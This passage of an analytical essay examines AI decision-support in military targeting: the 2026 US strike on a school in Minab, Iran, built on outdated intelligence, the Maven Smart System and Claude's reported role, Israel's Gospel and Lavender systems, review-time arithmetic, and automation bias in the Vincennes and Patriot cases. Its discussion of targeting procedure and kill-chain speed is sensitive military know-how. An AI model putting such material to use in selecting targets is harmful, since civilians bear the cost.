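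The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which US staff develop targets. A US official gave the AP a similar account in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The official said one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the finding did not spread widely enough between staffs and agencies, and the people who developed targets did not know. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

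The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used to plan the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. Old imagery alone would then not explain the error, since somebody must also have missed what the images showed or failed to record it.

Officials had a later chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that senior officials received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams recounts. The Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. Two of the sources said commanders passed over the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay target lists at the start of the war. It is less clear whether an alert concerned this building or the list in general. Analysts had not managed to update everything before the strikes began.

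According to the *New York Times* report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but whether it also requested vetting of the underlying intelligence is unknown. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, although a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

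Military experts quoted in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would commonly have asked for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images. But a reviewer who sees only a building in a Guard compound, with no older image beside it, has little reason to request that comparison.

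The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and the school called parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. A teacher who survived said this was at about 11:16 and that the second missile hit less than a minute later. Some reports describe three strikes on the school. CNN found that fragments displayed by Iranian state media were consistent with a US Tomahawk cruise missile, but KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* notes that nobody could confirm where the fragments came from. Human Rights Watch analysed satellite imagery and found at least eight impact sites across the compound, which suggests an attack on a list of buildings that included the school.

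Whether commanders met the duty to verify depends on what was feasible. They had a very large number of targets to prepare, and no individual commander can be expected to search every intelligence tool for stray notes. But this was a fixed building that the United States had watched for years, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. The warnings reported by CNN matter most, because a commander who receives a warning that the data is old and has time to act on it has a much weaker defence than one who never learns of the problem and may have acted reasonably. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, called the decision to proceed "inexcusable".

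### Counting the dead

Most early casualty figures came from Iranian officials, since Iran kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 pupils, 26 teachers and four parents had died. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that the agency counted 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120 pupils. Iranian authorities then gave a total of 168, and told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died. State media reported 168 children and 14 adults, possibly mistaking the earlier total for the number of children.

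UN officials largely passed on reported numbers. A panel of UN experts cited reports that more than 160 children had been killed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, spoke of "a reported 168" pupils, staff and relatives in remarks carried by The News.

In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Its figure deserves the most weight because others can check the names, and the prosecutor's revised count is close to it.

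### The dispute over the cause

In the days after the strike, people suspected AI was to blame. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and command platform built by Palantir. It contains Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how far the military had relied on AI in Iran.

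Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people instead. They said the compound was a deliberate target that analysts had probably put on a list compiled over decades. According to the sources, human analysts missed changes in the satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare far more images and documents than a person can. Officials quoted by the *New York Times* also spoke of "human error in wartime".

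The timing supports them, because analysts classified the building years before anyone could have consulted a language model about it, and the note that would have corrected the record was already lost in 2019. Forces can misidentify targets without AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places Minab beside two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021.

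But the origin of the error only partly explains how the school came to be struck. Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so the school's record very probably passed through it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. An AI-generated list is hard to reconcile with the account that people compiled the list over decades. Both accounts could be true if software assembled the list for the first day from those older records, but nobody has confirmed this.

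In that case, the mistake about the building was human, and software would have passed it on quickly in a form that looked ready for use. Albergotti reports that Maven lets staff plan strikes in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Working faster removes some of the chances people had to notice a fence in a photograph by accident, unless someone adds a deliberate check to replace them.

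The evidence on language models is thinner and points mostly to a minor role. Early reports said Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and The Decoder repeats the figure. Albergotti describes a more limited job, scanning and summarising documents for Maven, and says models such as Claude are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Defense One (2026) also treats Claude as one component of the larger system. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. None of these accounts shows that Claude chose the school, but they don't rule out that it summarised a file containing the old classification and so repeated the same mistake once more.

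Another explanation for the bombing is the cuts to staff whose job was to protect civilians. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Hegseth cut drastically after taking office. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

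Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there, so the neglect began before the cuts. The analyst's note went astray three years before the centre existed. The cuts seem to have removed a chance to update the list, but it is unclear whether a full staff would have reviewed one school in Minab before the war.

### An investigation nobody can read

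The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. Central Command has held them since. The US military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages, but Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that as late as July nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Staff had finished the first two stages, which cover basic questions such as whether the missile hit its intended target, within a week of the strike.

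A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years and involving several layers. Cohen's other sources replied that both could have run at the same time. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. As a result, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

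In a speech reported in Channels Television's *UN Demands 'Justice' After Iran School Strike* (2026), Türk called on the attackers to investigate the strike promptly, fairly and openly. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report had still not appeared in early December. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month.

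*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. A force in the middle of a campaign will resist pausing everything, but it would more readily accept a narrower rule. When one target record proves badly wrong, staff would suspend every other target that depends on data of the same age or from the same source until someone has rechecked it. Manufacturers recall faulty batches on the same principle. The rule would have been useful in Iran, where the AP found that other places struck on the same day also had civilian features visible from the air.

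### Dates, second sources and owners

Several practical measures follow from Minab, and the sequence of events gives some idea of which would have worked.

Every fact in a target record needs its own origin and date, and the date should be when someone last observed the thing itself. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, so a single "last reviewed" date for the whole record could have been recent while the evidence was old. A record with separate dates and origins would have given the date of the newest image in which an analyst had confirmed the building's military use, and the analyst's name.

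Once facts are dated, a force can set rules for when they expire. These rules have to differ by type of fact, since a runway stays where it is for decades, a building in a town can change hands in a month, and a person's location may be out of date in minutes. It is harder to decide what happens when a fact expires. If the software only shows a warning, people can click past it, and according to CNN, commanders passed over such warnings before the Minab strike. A stronger rule would remove the target from the approval list until someone renews the fact with new evidence, since without that requirement overworked staff will just change the date.

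A hard stop causes delay. If 1,000 target records have expired and each takes half an hour to recheck, the work takes 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. That is a heavy burden in an emergency, but it seems reasonable before a war when the attacker chooses the starting date. A commander may need the power to override the stop for targets that appear at short notice, and the override record should then include the commander's name and reason.

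A second source should have a different origin from the first. In Minab, a recent satellite image, the school's website or a local business listing would have qualified, but a casualty estimate based on the target database would not. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could make this comparison automatically, for example by checking targets against Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. This seems one of the more promising uses of AI in targeting, because it would give people reasons to doubt a target rather than reassure them. But an enemy can post a false listing to shield a real base, and a village clinic may not appear on any map. An analyst should therefore review any mismatch, and the lack of a mismatch should not count as proof that the target is military.

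No-strike lists record what a force must not attack. Albergotti's experts said that the United States would have removed the Minab site from its target list if anyone there had identified it as a school. But a no-strike list protects only the places that somebody has entered, so it requires permanent staff in peacetime. Staff also need to compare it with the target list by location, because a comparison by name may miss a match if one list uses a school's name and the other an old base number.

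These checks work only if each one is assigned to a named person. The analyst who spotted the change in 2019 did the job well, but apparently nobody was responsible for entering the finding in the target database. The DIA supplied the data and Central Command turned it into coordinates, an arrangement that makes it easy for each to assume the other has verified the building. A force could instead name one person who owns the target record and must accept or reject every correction within a fixed time, another who confirms the second source, and a third who responds to every expiry warning before the target goes to the commander. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Naming the person responsible for each check would also let an investigator quickly find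 out who had failed to carry it out.

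## Time to decide and the number of targets

Checking when a satellite image was taken, finding a second source and comparing a target with the no-strike list all take time. The time available for each target depends on how many targets arrive that day and how many people review them. AI-DSS increase the number of targets, and armed forces also use these systems to manage with fewer people.

### From finding targets to reviewing them

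During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The Washington think tank CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from one commercial satellite company. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who set up Project Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Finding targets was the slow part, and the people who reviewed them could presumably keep up.

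The Maven Smart System takes over much of the information gathering. At Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. It puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target, but a person still has to confirm what is in the box. Once boxes appear faster than people can confirm them, human review limits how quickly targets can be processed.

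The time saved can go into better analysis or into more targets. By Cukor's figures, an analyst spent 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift on analysis. If software did all the collecting, that analyst could spend ten hours thinking about the same material, or get through 33 times as much material with no more thought about each item than before. What a force measures will influence that choice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven, judged the project by targeting efficiency.

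The commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit wanted to speed up the approval of targets as well as the search for them. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, a reprint of an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, quotes the commander's book on a "human bottleneck" both in locating targets and in deciding to approve them. Faster searching removes the first bottleneck without weakening any check. But approval is itself the check, so past some point a force can only speed it up by checking less.

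### Maven's speed and staffing

The 18th Airborne Corps specialises in rapid deployment. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, its targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US-led war that began in 2003. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so they tested the smaller cell's speed better than its ability to notice civilians in a building.

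Army leaders then adopted a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Twenty people working in parallel would have 72 seconds for each decision, and somewhat longer for hard cases if they could dismiss the easy ones quickly.

With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. A White House count reported by the Arms Control Association put the total above 13,000 after 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. That is an average of about 340 a day, a third of the first day's rate.

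It is less clear how quickly anyone decided. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a clip on Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* takes Cooper's remark as apparent confirmation that the US has reached 1,000 decisions an hour. That reads too much into the remark, since software can search a day of video in seconds without anyone making a decision.

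The pace may rise further. An unnamed official at the US satellite intelligence agency said large language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target would get a fiftieth of the review time it got before either technology.

### The arithmetic of review

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure describes the rate of strikes, and it doesn't mean that somebody had 86 seconds to decide on each. Several people can review targets at once, and staff may have vetted many of them long before the war. A more useful figure is the working time available for each target:

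minutes per target = (number of reviewers × minutes each one works) ÷ number of targets to review

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The figure of 20 comes from the exercise cell, whose members had other work besides review, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for Iran. The table changes one assumption at a time.

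| Assumption | Minutes of review per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 12 hours, 1,000 targets, all reviewed that day | 14.4 |
| Two people must review each target independently | 7.2 for each reviewer |
| Reviewers reject a third of candidates, so 1,000 strikes need 1,500 reviews | 9.6 |
| 60 reviewers | 43 |
| 5,000 targets | 2.9 |
| 340 targets, the daily average in Iran | 42 |
| Staff vetted 800 targets earlier and nobody rechecks them | 72 for each of the other 200 |
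| Staff vetted 800 targets earlier and recheck each for five minutes | 52 for each of the other 200 |

Earlier vetting helps more than tripling the staff, but it can give false confidence. Several reviews failed to correct the outdated record of the Minab school, and the 72-minute figure holds only if nobody rechecks buildings that were vetted earlier. Five minutes per building might be enough to compare an old image with a recent one. These checks would leave 20 fewer minutes for each of the other 200 targets, which seems reasonable if they catch a building that has changed use.

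Adding analysts does not give the person who makes the final approval more time for each target. One commander approving all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each. Dividing the approvals among ten officers would give each officer about seven minutes per target, but they might apply different standards for how much civilian harm is excessive.

Daily averages also don't show surges. Twenty reviewers who spend 14.4 minutes on each target can handle 83 in an hour. If 200 arrive in one hour, the reviewers can cut each check to six minutes or leave 117 targets waiting, and a unit under attack will be reluctant to wait.

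David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that the similar distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice because people under time pressure simply approve what the software recommends. The time per target gives some idea of who is right about a particular unit, since Deptula's distinction is plausible at 40 minutes per target but hard to defend at 40 seconds.

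### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about hurried review come from Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel reportedly used one system, Gospel, to recommend buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to mark people as suspects. Lavender marked tens of thousands of Gazans, according to a *+972* investigation that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

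According to the investigation, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes a source who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples of such errors, a man who shared a name with a Hamas member and a person who had inherited a phone number.

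At that error rate, a list of 10,000 names contains 1,000 wrong ones. Checking the whole list takes 56 hours of work at 20 seconds a name, or 1,667 hours at ten minutes a name. Twenty analysts on 12-hour shifts could complete the longer check in a week. Ten minutes may still be too short to establish that somebody is a fighter, but a shortage of analysts doesn't seem enough to explain a 20-second check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that the cause is a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

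The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. In its response to the Guardian, it said that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (a reply also covered in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*). The AI Incident Database quotes an IDF rule that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of targets, and an earlier IDF acknowledgement that it used automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace". The rule and the 20-second checks could both be real, because the quoted wording sets no minimum time for an examination. Outsiders cannot tell how common the short checks were.

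The first reports also said the army would accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a later *New York Times* investigation that focused on such limits, reported an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on the day of the Hamas attack. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, according to a summary in *Dawn*.

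This evidence is broader than the evidence on Lavender. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* notes that the reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select or vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had remained lawful. To show the effect of the change, the newspaper used a count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, taken from Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

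Commanders chose those limits. Checking Lavender's names for longer would have taken some people who were not fighters off the list, but the neighbours of real fighters would have faced the same risk. Software may also have produced some of the numbers that commanders compared with the limits. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that seems to belong to a system for projecting civilian harm by area, and that was apparently published by mistake in the code of an Israeli military website.

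Still, a per-strike casualty limit allows more total harm as strikes become more frequent. With a limit of 20 civilians per strike, ten strikes a day could put 200 people at risk and a hundred could put 2,000 at risk, without anyone breaking the rule or deciding to accept more harm. A daily limit prevents that increase, but Israel removed its daily limit. Faster targeting may also lead to higher per-strike limits. People familiar with Israeli practice told reporters, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that automation had made the higher tolerance for civilian casualties possible by quickly producing large numbers of targets, many of them low-level militants.

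### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

Supporters of AI in targeting expect it to make strikes more accurate. Joseph Votel, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that AI should help to select targets because it can process far more data than people can. Faster processing might also mean fresher information when the missile arrives, and fewer analysts working the sixteen-hour days of watching video that Stanley describes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. It bases this on the platform's features, such as a function that lets people validate AI labels, but the existence of that function doesn't show how carefully people use it.

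The claim that AI "reduces civilian harm" can also mean either that fewer civilians die per strike or that fewer die in total. For example, if a force carried out 100 strikes a month and killed 20 civilians before using AI, and with AI carries out 1,000 strikes a month and kills 100, deaths per strike have halved but total deaths are five times as high.

Shabibi (2026) disputes the supporters' case, writing in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article, which The Intercept published with Airwars in November, opens with the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat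 said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

In Barisha the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside, and during the raid the commander had little time to find out who they were. Faster detection therefore put people at risk whom a slower system would have missed. In another raid, the same detection might have saved soldiers from an ambush, so a single case cannot establish whether Maven does more harm than good.

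According to the headline, deaths rose when AI arrived. Even if the count is accurate, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the rise. Deaths also rise when a force carries out more strikes, fights in a city or loosens its rules, and recorded deaths rise when investigators get better at counting them. A stronger study would compare strikes made with Maven to similar strikes made without it in the same campaign, or units that received it early to units that received it late. It would have to adjust for the number of strikes but also report total deaths, because Maven may have caused some of the increase in strikes.

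Such a study needs records of which strikes used AI, but according to Airwars, the US military has no way of knowing whether a given strike did. Officials sometimes comment on a group of strikes as a whole. After US attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. That statement doesn't show what the software contributed to any one strike.

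The missing records are as much of a problem for Maven's supporters as for its critics, so The Intercept's more modest claim, that nobody has shown a benefit, is better supported than its headline. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that a force cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of operations that involve them. He adds that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

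The evidence from Iran is not yet enough to answer the question. Vision of Humanity reports that a US-based monitoring group has recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. Israel was also striking Iran, so dividing that toll by the 13,000 US targets would not give a meaningful death rate for US strikes.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, members of Congress heard evidence on military AI at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions and warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights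 Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was listed who could have explained how long reviews take. Four months earlier, Stanley had presented the speed of targeting to another group of House members as proof of success.

One of the five, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, described the concern more fully to Newsweek in November, saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target and that mistakes will follow. Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. O'Connor reports that Cooper told Washington in July that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, but the war continued.

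### Limits on pace

Human Rights Watch makes the strictest proposal: an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. A moratorium would stop software from overwhelming reviewers with targets, but the armed forces that have invested most in AI are the least likely to accept it. Other measures would keep the software but limit the pace of targeting.

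A minimum review time is the simplest safeguard. If the minimum were 30 minutes for each person on a target list, a 20-second approval would be recorded as a breach, and evidence of it would not depend on one source's account. An officer could still wait out the 30 minutes without reading anything, so the record should also show which intelligence sources the officer opened.

A minimum review time has little effect unless the number of targets is limited to what the staff can review. Twenty reviewers who work 12 hours and spend at least 30 minutes on each target can review at most 480 a day, so that would be the cap. A commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more reviewers or have targets vetted earlier. The cap should apply to recommendations entering the queue as well as strikes leaving it, because a reviewer with 3,000 cases waiting will feel pressure to hurry. A daily limit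 on expected civilian harm, like the one Israel dropped, would address the separate danger that the harm from many individually permitted strikes adds up.

Doubtful targets and populated sites need longer review. The US Army already has a process called Sensitive Target Approval and Review, and the 18th Airborne Corps has completed it within two hours with the help of software, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Slower reviews can therefore run alongside fast targeting, but they take up reviewers' time. If 100 of 1,000 targets each take two hours of one person's time, they use 12,000 of the 14,400 minutes available, which leaves less than three minutes for each of the other 900. The force therefore needs separate staff for the slower reviews, or it has to strike fewer targets that day.

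Somebody must also decide which targets take the slower path. Sorting them by the label in the target record would have put the Minab school on the fast path, because it was labelled a naval building. Better criteria would be the number of homes nearby, the age of the latest image, and whether sources disagree.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) objects to placing so much weight on the final approval. Its argument resembles Wood's case for limits set in advance, but adds confidence thresholds and conditions for aborting. The person giving that approval may have been awake for 18 hours and have only seconds to decide, and their click "may also become a ritual". The argument is persuasive for incoming missiles, where no useful minimum decision time is possible, but less so for a building in a town, because general limits set in advance cannot establish who is inside that day.

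Overload led to deaths before modern AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A minimum review time of half an hour would not have helped a crew who believed they were under attack. They needed fewer things to deal with at once, which a cap on incoming recommendations can provide.

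Delay can also lead to deaths. If a missile crew is about to fire on a city, half an hour of review may give it time to kill the people the strike was meant to protect. Waiting can harm civilians near the target too, for instance if a commander misses the ten minutes when a fighter is alone on an empty road. But the argument for acting quickly is much weaker for the industrial sites in the White House's count, since a factory will usually still be there the next day. Air defences fall in between, because even a fixed battery endangers pilots for as long as it works.

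The time allowed for review should therefore depend on what is likely to happen while the force waits. An officer who wanted to shorten a review could be required to record whom the delay would endanger and how soon, and keeping up the number of strikes would not be an acceptable reason.

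## Over-reliance and unwarranted distrust

A reviewer with half an hour for each target can still accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one, and both mistakes have contributed to deaths in war. Automation bias accounts for many of the mistaken acceptances. Mistaken rejections often come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

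### Errors of commission and omission

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. A person makes an error of commission by following incorrect output, for example when an analyst reports a farm building as a rocket store because the software labelled it one. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Suppose software that should warn planners about protected sites near a target misses a small clinic. A planner who doesn't check the map because there was no warning makes this second kind of error. Such errors are harder to notice because there is no output to examine.

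Algorithm aversion in targeting can lead to civilian deaths, because AI-DSS produce warnings as well as target nominations. Rejecting a nomination means one fewer strike, but a planner who has seen three false alarms about clinics may dismiss a fourth warning that is correct, and patients may die as a result.

Following advice that turns out to be wrong does not by itself show bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and the person could not do better alone, accepting its output is reasonable and the one error is bad luck. To call it bias, we need to know how reliable the system was, how well the person would have done without it, and what else they could have checked. We can seldom learn all three from a single accident.

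### The Vincennes and the Tornado

The usual example of a crew overriding a correct machine is that of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship carried Aegis, an automated system for tracking and engaging air threats. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the official investigation's finding that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter jet, possibly to attack them.

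Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more complicated account. Aegis detected the airliner's civilian transponder signal soon after take-off, but an operator had mistakenly linked the flight to a military signal from a plane on the ground at the same airport. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the link because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both signals. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the route crossed a time zone and the airliner was late. The crew did not act on the correct data they had, but they did not simply reject a clear identification by the system. Stress and confusion seem to explain their mistake as much as distrust does.

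The opposite error happened in Kuwait in March 2003, when a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both airmen. Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, received no reply, and fired.

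The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

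Over-reliance was only part of the cause. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including a fault in the Tornado's transponder and classification criteria that were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also followed their rules of engagement, and a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for them. With one minute to decide and no good second source, many crews would probably have fired, so the crew's training and doctrine are easier to criticise than their decision.

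Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, but Kahn and colleagues show that the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment might fail. Yet a 1991 Navy training manual told crews to assume that an aircraft was hostile if time was short and it had not sent the correct transponder reply. Crews that learn to doubt their equipment still need another basis for deciding, and assuming by default that an aircraft is hostile can endanger civilians more than the equipment does.

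*Machine Failing* (2024) traces military software accidents back to when forces buy and develop the software. If operators can comment only during final testing, their feedback comes too late to change the basic design, and they may end up with a confusing interface. Such design problems and automation bias could both have contributed to the Patriot accidents. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, criticised Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy. An army that blames only its crews' bias may retrain them without changing the display.

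### Why accuracy can weaken the check

A more accurate system gives reviewers fewer errors to catch, but it can also make them worse at catching those that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that a reviewer who checks 200 recommendations and finds nothing wrong learns to see checking as wasted effort, and may no longer be checking when the 201st is wrong.

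A whole organisation can also rely too much on automation. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air defence systems. After using Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became complacent about the system's automatic mode and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The general in charge of Army air defence asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant while monitoring a system that almost always works.

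Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters:

errors let through = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an AI-DSS makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. The table varies the share of errors that reviewers catch, the number of recommendations and the system's accuracy.

| Recommendations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors let through |
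|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 20% | 40 |
| 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 80% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 20% | 16 |

If the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, four times as many errors get through. If the volume grows fivefold, five times as many get through even if reviewers stay just as careful, which would require about five times as much reviewing time. In the last row, the developer has cut the system's errors by more than half. If reviewers respond by becoming less careful and their catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, 16 errors get through, compared with 10 before the improvement. The figures are invented, but they show why a commander cannot tell from a developer's accuracy score how many mistakes will reach the approval list.

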